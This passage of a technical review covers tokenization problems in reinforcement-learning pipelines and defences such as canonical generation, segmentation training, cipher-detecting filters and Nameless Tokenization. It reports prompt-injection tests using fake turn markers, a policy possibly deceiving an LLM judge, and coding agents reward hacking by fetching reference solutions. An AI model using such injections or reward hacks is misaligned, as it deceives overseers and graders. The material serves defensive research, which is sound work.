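For a single prompt and response, the software can keep the token IDs. Agents make this harder, because a program has to read each response, run any tool calls in it and send the extended conversation back to the model. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the example of a model that uses a calculator to answer "What's 2+2?" The table shows such a run in a pipeline that stores the conversation as text. The chat template in the table is a small program that turns a list of messages into one string, with markers that show who wrote each message.

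| Step | What the software does | What can happen to the model's token IDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renders the question with the chat template, tokenizes it and sends it to the model | Nothing, as the model has not written anything yet |
| 2 | Collects the model's reasoning and calculator request as token IDs | Nothing |
| 3 | Decodes the IDs and converts the request into structured data | The original spacing can get lost, and the software may correct errors |
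| 4 | Runs the calculator and adds the result to the conversation | Nothing |
| 5 | Renders the whole conversation as text again | The template may drop earlier reasoning or write the request with different spacing |
| 6 | Tokenizes this text as the prompt for the next response | Non-canonical tokens become canonical ones |
| 7 | Collects the final answer as token IDs | Nothing |
| 8 | Renders and tokenizes the finished conversation for the update | The changes from steps 5 and 6 can happen again, now to the final answer as well |

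As an example of step 6, vLLM's post describes a model that writes "HAVING" as the tokens "H" and "AVING". The tokenizer later splits the same word into "HAV" and "ING".

The changes at steps 3 and 5 usually alter the text too, so they are formatting errors more than tokenization errors. In tests that Dong and Qin constructed, applying the chat template again preserved the text in only 2 of 6 cases, and rewriting a tool request preserved it in none of 9. These errors can still harm training. If the software corrects a malformed request, the update uses the corrected version, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid the mistake.

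### How far re-encoding moves one update

Dong and Qin measured the effect of changing only the tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to add three-digit numbers. They computed two updates from the same weights and the same eight responses, with identical rewards and advantages. One update used the tokens the model had sampled, and the other used the same text with some tokens split in two.

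If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes that the two updates make to the trained weights, the distance between them is

c = ‖ΔW₁ − ΔW₂‖ / (½ · (‖ΔW₁‖ + ‖ΔW₂‖))

For updates of equal length, c is 0 if they are identical, 1.41 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

To judge whether a given distance is large, Dong and Qin also computed an update on eight different responses from the same task, and measured its distance from the original update. This reference distance averaged 1.16. They then took the ratio

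R = (mean c after splitting tokens) / (mean c after replacing the batch)

Splitting one random token per response, or about one token in 25, changed the update more than half as much as replacing all the training examples did (R = 0.556). For updates of equal length, this corresponds to an angle of roughly 38 degrees between the original and changed updates, compared with roughly 70 degrees for a different batch.

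| Tokens split | R |
|---|---|
| 3% of tokens, at random | 0.475 |
| One per response, the latest possible | 0.433 |
| One per response, at random | 0.556 |
| One per response, the earliest possible | 0.715 |
| 10% of tokens, at random | 0.730 |
| A third of tokens, at random | 0.945 |

R also rose with the share of split tokens in three larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Early splits had more effect than late ones, but the early and late tokens were also different words, so position may not be the only reason.

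Some of the effect comes from the training method. Dong and Qin used AdamW, a common optimiser whose first step changes each weight by about the same amount, however small its gradient. This can exaggerate the effect of a minor edit. When they compared the raw gradients instead, R for one random split fell from 0.556 to 0.426. Most of their experiments also trained only a small set of added weights. Training the whole model lowered the average R from 0.764 to 0.511.

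### Whether the errors add up

If re-encoding displaced each update in a random direction, the displacements would largely cancel over many batches. Dong and Qin therefore measured the alignment ρ between the displacements of different batches, where a displacement is the difference between the original and re-encoded updates. An alignment of 0 means the displacements share no direction, and 1 means they are identical.

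The alignment was 0.145 when they split a third of the tokens, 0.160 when they split the earliest possible token in each response and 0.037 when they split one at random. Replacing the batch gave about 0.01. The squared length of the sum of N displacements is

N · D² · (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where D² is their average squared length. With ρ = 0.145 and eight batches, the last factor is about 2, so the shared direction contributes as much as the random part. With ρ = 0.037, this takes 28 batches.

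The evidence is weaker for light re-encoding, because the alignment from replacing the batch varied by about 0.02 between measurements. Dong and Qin also compared batches only at the same point in training. They found alignment at later points too, but did not check whether the direction had changed, so the errors might still cancel over a whole run.

### Why different weights do not repair the update

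Developers might try to correct the update by giving the re-encoded tokens more or less weight. Dong and Qin prove that, in a simplified model where the policy is a table of probabilities, this cannot work in general.

Suppose the policy writes aa with probability 0.1, ab with 0.4, ba with 0.4 and bb with 0.1. One tokenizer makes each string a single token, so its table has one row with four entries. Another makes each letter a token, so its table has three rows: one for the first letter, one for the second letter after a, and one for the second letter after b. Both tables start with the same probabilities for the four strings.

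Now the policy writes "ab" and receives a reward. In the first table, the update raises the score of ab and lowers the score of every other string in proportion to its probability. With a step size of 1, the score of ba falls by 0.4 and that of bb by 0.1. At the start, ba is four times as likely as bb. After the update, the ratio is

4 × e^(−0.4 + 0.1) ≈ 3.0

In the second table, writing "ab" uses only the row for the first letter and the row for what follows "a". The update doesn't change the row for what follows "b", so "ba" stays exactly four times as likely as "bb", whatever weights the trainer gives the two tokens.

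The two tables can therefore agree only if the first update has a step size of zero, in which case the second update must also change nothing. The same argument works whenever ba and bb have different probabilities, and it covers any weights, including those based on length or probability ratios.

In a real network, the "rows" share parameters, so the proof does not apply directly. Dong and Qin tested five common ways of weighting tokens in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and re-encoding changed the update substantially under all five.

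### How much re-encoding happens in practice

Dong and Qin chose how many tokens to split in these experiments. To measure how often re-encoding changes tokens without deliberate splitting, they sampled 2,048 responses from each of four models in each of three settings: addition, grade-school mathematics with a chat template, and grade-school mathematics without one. They then decoded and re-encoded the responses.

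Re-encoding changed up to 5.2% of the responses, but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. The high response rates came from Qwen2.5-0.5B on the mathematics problems. In every other setting, at most 0.39% of responses changed. The lightest splitting in the update experiments affected 3% of tokens, more than 37 times the highest share of tokens changed in this audit.

Most of the natural changes also went in the opposite direction, toward fewer tokens. Of 274 changed passages, 201 had fewer tokens after re-encoding, 65 had the same number with different boundaries, and 8 had more. Dong and Qin could not test merging on a comparable scale because the responses contained too few tokens that could be merged.

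The audit covers short answers to arithmetic and English-language mathematics problems. Geh and colleagues found that non-canonical output was mostly code or text in other languages, so a coding agent might produce more of it.

Dong and Qin also tested whether re-encoding lowers accuracy after a full training run. They trained 18 pairs of models on grade-school mathematics. In each pair, one model learned from the sampled tokens and the other from the same responses with 10% of the tokens split. The models trained on the sampled tokens were more accurate in 14 of the 18 pairs. Their average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true difference could be zero.

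Dong and Qin's preregistered analysis gave a clearer result, a lead of 2.9 points with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But it excluded pairs in which the model trained on sampled tokens scored below 10%. This removed two pairs, both won by the model trained on split tokens, so they prefer the result for all 18 pairs.

Chance differences were large in comparison. The gap in final accuracy between paired models that differed only in the order of their training data had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Even a 10% split had no clear effect on average accuracy, so re-encoding that preserves the text probably does little harm to accuracy in pipelines like the ones audited.

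### Systems that keep the token IDs

Several training systems described in 2026 avoid the problem by training on the same token IDs that the policy sampled. Hugging Face sums up the method as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". The software adds the sampled IDs to a running sequence and decodes them only to check for tool calls. It tokenizes each tool result separately and appends those IDs to the sequence. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach.

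This works only if adding a tool's result doesn't change how the chat template renders the earlier conversation. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families, and 18 passed. The exception, Qwen3, needed a one-line change.

Many existing agents exchange text with the model, so the training software has to record the token IDs somewhere between the two. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a proxy that forwards the agent's requests and stores the tokens the model samples. In the training system Miles, a server stores the IDs and tokenizes only new messages.

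The server must match each message the agent sends back to its stored token IDs. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that the server's loosest matching setting compares only each message's author and visible text. Two messages that request different tools can then be treated as the same, in which case the policy trains on a request it never made. The server also cannot handle images or video yet.

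Keeping the IDs can require more computation, because the simplest way to keep them is to treat every call to the model as a separate training example and process the earlier conversation again each time. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) estimates that combining the 30 to 50 calls of a typical programming task into one sequence cuts the computation by about a factor of ten. In Xu and colleagues' test, combining calls reduced the number of updates from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 to 35.2 minutes.

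Model calls can be safely combined into one training example only if each new prompt starts with exactly the token IDs from the previous call. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that starts a new example when this condition fails. In one run with a coding agent, only 36% of attempts stayed in a single example, and the average attempt produced 2.4 examples. Re-encoding explains only some of these splits, which can also happen when an agent summarises its history or hands work to other agents.

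Some systems put the original token IDs back into the next prompt to combine the calls. He et al. point out that this can create a new mismatch. If the model read "HAV" and "ING" in its next prompt but the update uses "H" and "AVING", the trainer evaluates the later tokens in a context the model never saw.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a large model to work in a computer terminal. In 1,402 samples, every token that the update reinforced or discouraged matched the one the model had sampled. But where the next prompt contained a re-encoded copy of a response, their software kept the original tokens for training, so the context of later tokens could still differ from the one the model saw when generating them. The average gap between the log-probabilities in generation and training fell from 0.021 to 0.013. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from keeping the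 original token IDs, because the team introduced another fix at the same time, which makes training use the same parts of the network as generation.

Keeping the token IDs doesn't help once an agent has replaced its earlier work with a summary. Hugging Face recommends using everything up to the last such edit only as context and training on what comes after it. In a long agent run, that can leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

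### Distorted learning without a gain

Re-encoding differs from reward hacking because the policy doesn't score higher as a result. The error arises after scoring, in the update.

Re-encoding can also distort the advantages. Suppose one attempt earns a reward of 1 for succeeding, another earns 0 for failing, and broken token sequences split the successful attempt into three training examples. The mean reward is 0.5 over attempts but 0.75 over examples. If the mean over examples is used, the success gets an advantage of only +0.25 and the failure gets −0.75, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. He et al. recommend averaging over attempts because the number of examples per attempt is partly accidental.

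Xu and colleagues observed their coding agents hacking the reward by searching a project's version history for the reference solution or downloading the original source code from the internet. Neither hack involved token IDs. They also report "significant reward hacking" when they treated each model call as a separate example and gave it the reward for the whole session, which they blame on imprecise credit assignment. Re-encoding is an unlikely cause, because this method kept the sampled token IDs of every call.

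Re-encoding may prevent one kind of exploit. Suppose a length penalty counts the sampled tokens, and the policy reduces the penalty by writing "tongueless" in two tokens instead of Gemma's canonical three. If the trainer re-encodes the text, the update reinforces the three canonical tokens, so the policy does not learn the shorter encoding. If the pipeline fixes retokenization drift by keeping the sampled IDs, the update reinforces the two-token encoding, and the policy could learn the exploit. Dong and Qin did not test whether a policy would.

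### Evidence that would show a learned exploit

Unusual tokens in a policy's output would not prove that it had learned to exploit its segmentation. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) explains that training on final answers puts no pressure on the wording of the reasoning, which can drift far from ordinary language. Segmentations might drift in the same way without earning extra reward.

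A better test would score each response twice, once with the policy's own tokens s and once with the canonical tokens for the same text:

gain = r(s) − r(enc(dec(s)))

Here r is the full reward, including any length penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, the shorter version of "tongueless" has a gain of 0.01. If the average gain rose during training, the policy would be getting more reward from its choice of tokens. Digit groupings that help the policy calculate would not produce a gain by themselves, because the text is the same in both terms.

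Researchers would also need control runs with a reward that ignores token IDs. If the same segmentations became common in those runs, the reward could not be the cause. They should repeat both kinds of run several times, since Clark and colleagues found that a model's wording can settle on either of two options by chance.

The checks built into current systems could miss such an exploit. Miles compares its stored tokens with a fresh encoding of the conversation, but according to LMSYS, Miles accepts any difference that decodes to the same text. A developer could still calculate the gain afterwards from the stored IDs. Dong and Qin's figure of at most 0.08% of tokens could serve as a baseline, since they measured it on models before this training. They did not repeat the audit on trained policies, so the figure cannot show whether non-canonical tokens become more common during training.

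## Trials of defences that keep the tokenizer

Developers can deal with some of the gaps between tokens and text without replacing the tokenizer. They can re-encode what a system reads, restrict what a model writes, train models on varied segmentations, or check text as it enters the tokenizer. Researchers have tested these defences on ordinary generation and on inputs they chose themselves, but not on policies in reinforcement learning.

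### Re-encoding the input

The simplest defence decodes incoming token IDs to text and encodes the text again. This restores the canonical segmentation, so a scorer that runs after this step gives every segmentation of a text the same score. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) calls re-encoding an obvious defence and points out that a company can also block unusual segmentations by accepting only text from its customers. However, some customers need to send token IDs, for example for fine-tuning. Neither measure protects a model with downloadable weights, because whoever runs the model can skip both.

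In reinforcement learning, a developer could re-encode the copy of a response that goes to the reward model and still update the policy on the original token IDs. A length penalty could also use the re-encoded token count, so the policy couldn't lower the penalty by splitting the same text into different tokens. Token counts for equivalent text would still differ between languages.

Re-encoding can also merge the pieces of a rare name into an under-trained token. It would undo a repair like GlitchPatch, so the repair has to run after re-encoding.

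Re-encoding doesn't help when the text itself has been altered. If someone types "hne" instead of "hen", the toy tokenizer produces h, n, e, which is already canonical. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such typos in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) by changing 10% of the words in each question. Replacing letters with neighbouring keys lowered Qwen3.5 9B's score on grade-school mathematics from 84.5% to 70.6%, and swapping adjacent characters lowered it to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" hardly changed the score (84.0%). Most of the mathematics failures came from mistyped numbers, which no tokenizer can recover.

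Zhu and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to typos breaking words into unusual tokens, not to the extra length. Their direct comparison is weak evidence for this. On 500 problems with equal token counts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.2% with wrong-key typos and 66.2% with harmless padding, a difference of ten problems. With swapped characters, which broke up the words just as much, it scored 68.2%, better than with padding. A regression on 4,160 examples gives better support, because fragmentation predicted which answers turned wrong even after controlling for token count.

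Spell-checking, asking a model to correct the text first, and step-by-step reasoning did not consistently restore accuracy. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to wrong keys with its reasoning mode on (14.7 points) than with it off (9.3). A check at the tokenizer reliably detected broken words but could not recover the originals.

### Canonical generation

Unlike re-encoding, which controls what a system reads, canonical generation controls what a model writes. At each step, it rules out every token that would make the output up to that point non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues propose it as a remedy for price differences.

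Checking at each step is enough because adding tokens to a non-canonical sequence can never make it canonical. Chatzi and colleagues prove this for byte-pair encoding and two other common kinds of tokenizer. For byte-pair encoding, suppose a sequence s followed by a token t is canonical. No merge can have crossed the boundary between s and t, or the boundary would not exist. The merges that built s therefore involved only the text of s, and the tokenizer would make the same merges in the same order when encoding that text alone. So s must be canonical too. In the toy vocabulary, once the model has written T and he, no later token can make the sequence canonical, because the tokenizer will always merge those two tokens into The.

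Real tokenizers first cut text into chunks, roughly words, and encode each one separately. The result still holds if every prefix of a valid chunk is also a valid chunk. This is true of most tokenizers, with some exceptions for spaces and English contractions.

If d(t) is the model's probability for the next token t, canonical generation replaces it with

d̃(t) = d(t) / Z if s followed by t is canonical, and 0 otherwise

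where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose that after "T" the model gives o a probability of 0.6, r 0.3 and he 0.1. The method rules out he, so Z is 0.9, and the probabilities of o and r rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

Checking every token in a large vocabulary at each step would be slow, so the sampler adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability. It ranks the tokens by the result and takes the first one that passes the check. This is mathematically equivalent to sampling from d̃ and needs fewer than 1/Z checks (1.11 in the example) on average. With byte-pair encoding, each check only re-encodes the previous token and the candidate.

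Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on outputs that had become non-canonical under normal generation. They went back to the token where this happened and sampled ten continuations with each method. The table shows the results for German. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, normal | Llama 3.1 8B, canonical | Qwen2.5 7B, normal | Qwen2.5 7B, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
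| Spelling correction | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Rephrasing | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Most of the differences are within the margin of error, but nearly all are in the direction of a slight loss. The largest was in Portuguese spelling correction, where Llama's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72. The loss is much smaller when averaged over all outputs, because the method leaves canonical outputs unchanged. Only 6% of Llama's German translations were non-canonical, so a loss of 0.02 on those lowers the overall average by about 0.001. Generation in German took at most 15% longer per token, and usually less.

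The loss in quality probably comes from dead ends. If the model writes "T" and then "h", both steps are canonical, but "e" can no longer follow because the tokenizer would merge the three letters into "The". The model has to write some other word, however unlikely. A name that is a single under-trained token causes a similar problem, since the model can no longer spell it in ordinary pieces.

*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, which independently proposed canonical generation, also describes a method that avoids these dead ends. The method generates a complete output, discards it if it is non-canonical and tries again. This preserves the relative probabilities of all canonical outputs, but it can be slow. For example, 44% of Qwen2.5's translations into Turkish were non-canonical, so a canonical output would take almost two attempts on average, or more if the non-canonical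 outputs are concentrated in certain prompts.

That 44% is far above Dong and Qin's maximum of 5.2% for arithmetic and English-language mathematics, so reinforcement learning may reinforce many more non-canonical tokens when a policy writes in Turkish.

With canonical generation, the policy could not sample such tokens, and re-encoding its responses would return the same IDs. The trainer would have to apply the same restriction when computing probabilities, or they would not match the ones used for sampling. The policy would also lose segmentations that legitimately help it, such as grouping digits from the right.

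### Training on random segmentations

A model can also learn to handle unusual segmentations if it sees them in training. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) traces the idea to machine translation research from 2018 and 2020, and cites a later study in which such training improved multilingual models by up to 2.5 points. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* compares several ways of choosing the segmentations.

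| Scheme | How it chooses a segmentation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| BPE-dropout | Encodes the text as usual, but skips merges at random | The number of splits is hard to control |
| StochasTok | Repeatedly picks a token and splits it in two | Favours some segmentations and cannot reach others |
| StochasTok-uni | Decides how many pieces each token gets, then picks evenly among the ways to cut it | Only splits canonical tokens, so it never removes a canonical boundary |
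| Uniform-k | Picks evenly among all segmentations of the text at a set distance from the canonical one | Needs more computation |

For example, a vocabulary might contain re, vol and ution, but neither revol nor volution. StochasTok cannot then split "revolution" into re, vol and ution, because its first split would have to produce one of the missing tokens. The other three schemes do not split tokens into pairs, though BPE-dropout also produces some segmentations far more often than others.

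The main experiment fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most of a given letter. The table shows the model's accuracy after fine-tuning with about one extra split for every ten tokens. The test segmentations were drawn uniformly from all valid ones.

| Segmentations in fine-tuning | Canonical questions | Randomly segmented questions |
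|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok-uni | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Uniform-k | 93.8% | 89.0% |

In a harder test, the researchers searched for a segmentation of each question that would make the model answer wrongly. The canonically trained model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, while a model trained with Uniform-k still got 69.6% right. Training on random segmentations therefore helps a great deal, but this kind of search still finds many errors.

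The number of segmentations a scheme can reach apparently matters more than how evenly it samples them, although the paper credits the even sampling for much of the gain. In one of the paper's follow-up tests, letting StochasTok reach more segmentations improved robustness to the harder searches, while sampling more evenly from the same limited set made no significant difference.

BPE-dropout also made models more robust than canonical training did. The more even schemes did as well or better at similar strengths, but the strengths are hard to match. In 50,000 encodings of one sentence, with half of the merges skipped on average, BPE-dropout added from 6 to 44 splits.

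Fine-tuning this way did not slow the model down or noticeably lower its accuracy on canonical text. However, pretraining a very small model (50 million parameters) on random segmentations made it worse at predicting canonical text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 29.8 to 53.1 because the model had also learned to assign probability to non-canonical tokens. On heavily re-segmented text, perplexity fell from 474.7 to 30.3.

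This drawback suggests using the method on scorers rather than policies. A policy that learns to predict random segmentations will probably write more of them. A reward model or classifier outputs only a score or a label, so developers can vary its input without that side effect. They can also avoid the problem when fine-tuning a policy by re-segmenting only the prompt and keeping the answer canonical.

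The spelling questions are an unusual test, however, because splitting a word reveals its letters. This probably explains why one model did better on randomly segmented questions (97.6%) than on canonical ones (94.8%). Splitting words does not help a scorer in this way when it judges whether an essay is good or a request is harmful. The models were also trained and tested on the same type of question. Ghosh and Jyothi note that research on this kind of training is mostly in English.

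There is little evidence that the method helps with typos. The small model pretrained on random segmentations correctly answered 41.5% of questions with keyboard errors, against 29.3% for the model pretrained on canonical ones. Those percentages match 17 and 12 correct answers out of 41, so the difference could easily be chance. Across all the altered questions in that test, the model pretrained on random segmentations was slightly less accurate (36.2% against 37.5%).

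Another version needs even less compute because it changes only the prompt. When the prompt contained five solved examples in canonical tokens, the adversarial search cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 83.8% to 18.8%. With randomly segmented examples, the model still scored about 50% under the search.

### Flagging text with few characters per token

The tokenizer can also help detect requests disguised to get past a safety filter. Ordinary English has several characters per token, but enciphered text breaks into shorter pieces because it contains few strings that the tokenizer has learned. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this difference to flag any text whose average number of characters per token falls below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. In the paper's example, that tokenizer splits 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, or 4.8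 characters per token. The same passage in a simple cipher takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter adds almost no computation because the system has to tokenize the text anyway.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each. Across four tokenizers, its accuracy was 99.7% to 99.9%. They appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts, so results on new text might be slightly worse.

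Most real prompts are not disguised, so the rate of false alarms matters more than overall accuracy. The paper does not report this rate, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. When Zychlinski and Kainan compared ordinary prompts with one type of disguise at a time, accuracy with GPT-4o's tokenizer was 99.6% for four of the five types. The identical figures suggest that nearly all the errors were false alarms on the same ordinary prompts. Those prompts made up half of each comparison, which would mean that about 0.8% of them were flagged wrongly. At that rate, a service that receives a million English prompts a day would flag about 8,000 harmless ones.

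The filter fails in some other languages. It would flag almost all ordinary Chinese text, for which Ren and colleagues cite 1.33 characters per token. Chatzi and colleagues note that in most non-Latin scripts, a token very often holds at most one character.

Zychlinski and Kainan suggest using GPT-2's older tokenizer to recognise such scripts. This tokenizer often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens, and each fragment decodes to at least one placeholder symbol. They decode every token separately, add up the lengths of the decoded pieces and divide by the length of the original text. The result is 1 for plain Latin text and more than 1 for Chinese or Arabic. For example, three Chinese characters that take six tokens give at least 6 / 3 = 2. The system can then exempt these scripts from the threshold, but it no longer catches disguised text written in them.

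The second tokenizer does not help with languages that use plain Latin letters but are split into many tokens. In Câmara's comparison, Swahili took about twice as many tokens as English with Qwen2.5's tokenizer. If a Swahili text has about as many characters as its English equivalent, it averages roughly 2.4 characters per token. This is below the threshold of 2.69 for Qwen 3, so the filter might flag a lot of ordinary Swahili.

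A prompt can also hide a short disguised passage in normal text. To find it, the filter can check a few tokens at a time. Zychlinski and Kainan give an example of this but no error rate. A single rare name or typo could trigger a false alarm in such a short window.

A developer could run the same check on the tokens a policy samples. It would catch a model that writes English in twice the canonical number of tokens, but not one that occasionally splits a word. The ratio of sampled tokens to canonical tokens would be a better test because it works in every language.

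### Keeping user text from becoming control tokens

Chat models rely on control tokens, reserved IDs that mark where a speaker's turn, a tool's result or a piece of reasoning begins and ends. Each control token also has a text form, which the tokenizer normally converts to the reserved ID wherever it occurs, even in a user's message or a web page the model is reading. Someone who writes the message or page can therefore include that text to make what follows look like another speaker's turn.

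The text of a marker can be encoded as either its reserved ID or a sequence of ordinary tokens. Re-encoding a response with a standard tokenizer does not make it safe, because a marker spelled out in ordinary tokens becomes the real control token.

In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited the tokenizers of 256 popular open models and found that all of them could convert user text to control tokens. Developers usually recommend a setting that treats special tokens as plain text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on. The setting covers only tokens that the developers labelled as special, and many had not labelled the markers for tools and reasoning.

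Nameless Tokenization inserts the chat template's own markers directly as reserved IDs. It encodes all other text with a copy of the tokenizer that lacks the table linking marker text to those IDs. No message can then produce a control token, and every character still reaches the model.

To test how much protection this gives, Yang and colleagues added an instruction to the text in 296 simple tasks, telling the model to reply with a fixed code instead of doing the task. They inserted the instruction on its own, after a fake change of turn written in ordinary tokens, or after the same change of turn written in real control tokens. The table shows how often each model obeyed.

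| Model | No marker | Marker as ordinary text | Marker as control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 62.4% | 92.8% | 99.9% |

On average, the visible text of the marker raised the rate by 30.4 percentage points, and the reserved ID added only 7.1. In Gemma and Llama, nearly all of the increase came from the visible text. These models respond to text that looks like a change of speaker, even when the tokens are ordinary. GPT-OSS obeyed almost every time without any marker, so neither the text nor the ID could raise its rate much. The ID made a large difference only in Ministral, where it added 32.8 points.

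The ID mattered much more when the developer's instructions told the model to treat the user's message as data. Llama then obeyed the unmarked instruction only about 4% of the time, compared with 50.0% after a marker in ordinary text and 98.3% after real control tokens. For Ministral, the three figures were 0%, 23.3% and 99.0%. The fix also reduced Qwen3.8's rate for fake tool results, from 66.2% to 14.5% without the extra instruction and from 53.4% to 0.7% with it.

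The fix made things worse in one case, where the inserted text imitated a message from the developer. The average rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, and Llama's rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Real control tokens had put the instruction in a separate developer message, but the fix kept it in the user's turn, where these models were apparently more likely to follow it.

The fix barely changed accuracy on normal tasks, which was 88.9% with it and 89.1% without it. On tasks that involve the markers themselves, such as copying a log that contains them, the fix raised accuracy from 8.5% to 59.9%, while a filter that deletes the markers lowered it to 2.2%.

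An LLM judge's prompt contains the policy's response, so a policy could in principle write a marker that the judge mistakes for the end of the response. Nameless Tokenization would stop the marker from becoming a control token, but the marker's visible text might still mislead the judge. A judge that accepts empty answers needs retraining, since Nameless Tokenization would make no difference to it.

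The table shows how each defence addresses the three gaps. The entries for rare tokens are mostly inferred from how the defences work, because none of these trials tested rare tokens.

| Defence | One text, many token sequences | Tokens with little learned meaning | Token counts that do not track content | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding the input | Closed for the system that reads the text, except for control tokens | Can get worse, if ordinary pieces merge into an under-trained token | Each text has one count, but languages still differ | Users cannot send token IDs |
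| Canonical generation | Closed for the model's output | Can get worse, because the model cannot spell a rare name in pieces | Each text has one count, but languages still differ | Slightly lower quality and speed |
| Training on random segmentations | Narrowed | May give leftover fragments some training | Unchanged | Worse predictions of canonical text if used in pretraining |
| Characters-per-token filter | Flags only heavy splitting | May flag some strings that contain them | Unchanged; the filter uses this gap as a warning sign | False alarms, especially outside English |
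| Nameless Tokenization | Closed for control tokens in text | Unchanged | Unchanged | More obedience to fake developer messages |

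## Trials of byte-level models

A byte-level model reads and writes the 256 byte values directly, without a learned vocabulary. In UTF-8, "The hen" is the sequence 84, 104, 101, 32, 104, 101, 110, with one number for each letter and one for the space. The model predicts each byte from the bytes before it, just as an ordinary token-based model, or subword model, predicts the next token.

### Bytes and patches

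The main difficulty with byte-level models is that their sequences are longer. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) measured an average of 4.75 bytes per token in English web text with Llama 3's tokenizer. A model that processed each byte the way it processes a token would need almost five times as much computation for the same text. The computation for attention would increase even more, because it grows with the square of the sequence length.

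ByT5, a Google model from 2021, processed raw bytes without shortening the sequence. Most recent designs group neighbouring bytes into patches instead. A small encoder turns each patch into one vector, a large network processes the vectors, and a small decoder turns the result back into bytes. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) explains that the large network's workload depends mainly on the number of patches, rather than the number of bytes in each.

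Designs differ in where they end a patch. The simplest rule is to end each patch after a fixed number of bytes. With four bytes per patch, "The other hen" becomes "The ", "othe", "r he" and "n", which splits "other" and "hen". Ending patches at spaces gives "The ", "other " and "hen". The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, uses a small extra model to predict the next byte and starts a new patch where that prediction is uncertain, typically at the beginning of a word. In tests with up to 8 billion parameters, BLT could match subword models trained with the same amount of computation.

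H-Net, the design in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns its boundaries in training. It compares its internal representations of two neighbouring bytes, x and y, and computes

p = ½ · (1 − cos(x, y))

where cos is the cosine similarity. If p is at least 0.5, a new patch starts between the two bytes. A similarity of 0.6 gives p = 0.2, so the bytes stay together, while a similarity of −0.4 gives p = 0.7 and separates them.

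### Converting a subword model

*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes converting existing subword models to byte-level ones instead of training byte-level models from scratch. The team turned Olmo 3 7B into Bolmo 7B and OLMo 2 1B into Bolmo 1B, keeping each model's large network and adding a byte-level encoder and decoder around it.

In the first stage, Minixhofer and colleagues froze the large network and trained the new parts on about 43 billion bytes of text to imitate the parts they replaced. The new parts learned to end patches where the old tokenizer ended tokens, to produce patch vectors that affected the network much as the token embeddings did, and to give each patch the probability that the old model gave the matching token. In the second stage, the researchers trained the whole model on another 173 billion bytes, less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget.

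Bolmo has to look ahead to imitate a tokenizer, because where a token ends can depend on the next letter. In the toy vocabulary, a token ends after "he" in "her" but not in "hen". When Bolmo reads a prompt, it looks one byte ahead and matches the tokenizer's boundaries more than 99% of the time. When it generates text, the next byte does not exist yet, so it outputs each byte with a flag that shows whether the patch ends there, which makes 512 possible outputs.

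The table compares the average scores of Bolmo 7B and the model it came from.

| Tasks | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 75.1 | 56.0 |
| Code | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Multiple choice, science | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 75.8 | 77.7 |
| Other question answering and text completion | 70.9 | 72.4 |

Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the additional training rather than the switch to bytes. Bolmo's training data also included spelling exercises similar to one of the benchmarks. Olmo 3 still did worse than Bolmo on character tasks after further training on the same data, so the exercises do not fully explain Bolmo's lead.

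The code average does not show a difference between single and repeated attempts. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Bolmo solved 40.6% of the problems on the first attempt and Olmo 3 solved 49.0%. With 16 attempts per problem, Bolmo solved 74.7% and Olmo 3 solved 71.1%.

Over 22 tasks, the 1-billion-parameter models averaged 58.2 (Bolmo) and 58.3 (OLMo 2). One of those tasks is a spelling test on which Bolmo scored 60.0 and OLMo 2 scored 27.5. Without that test, Bolmo averages 58.2 and OLMo 2 averages 59.8.

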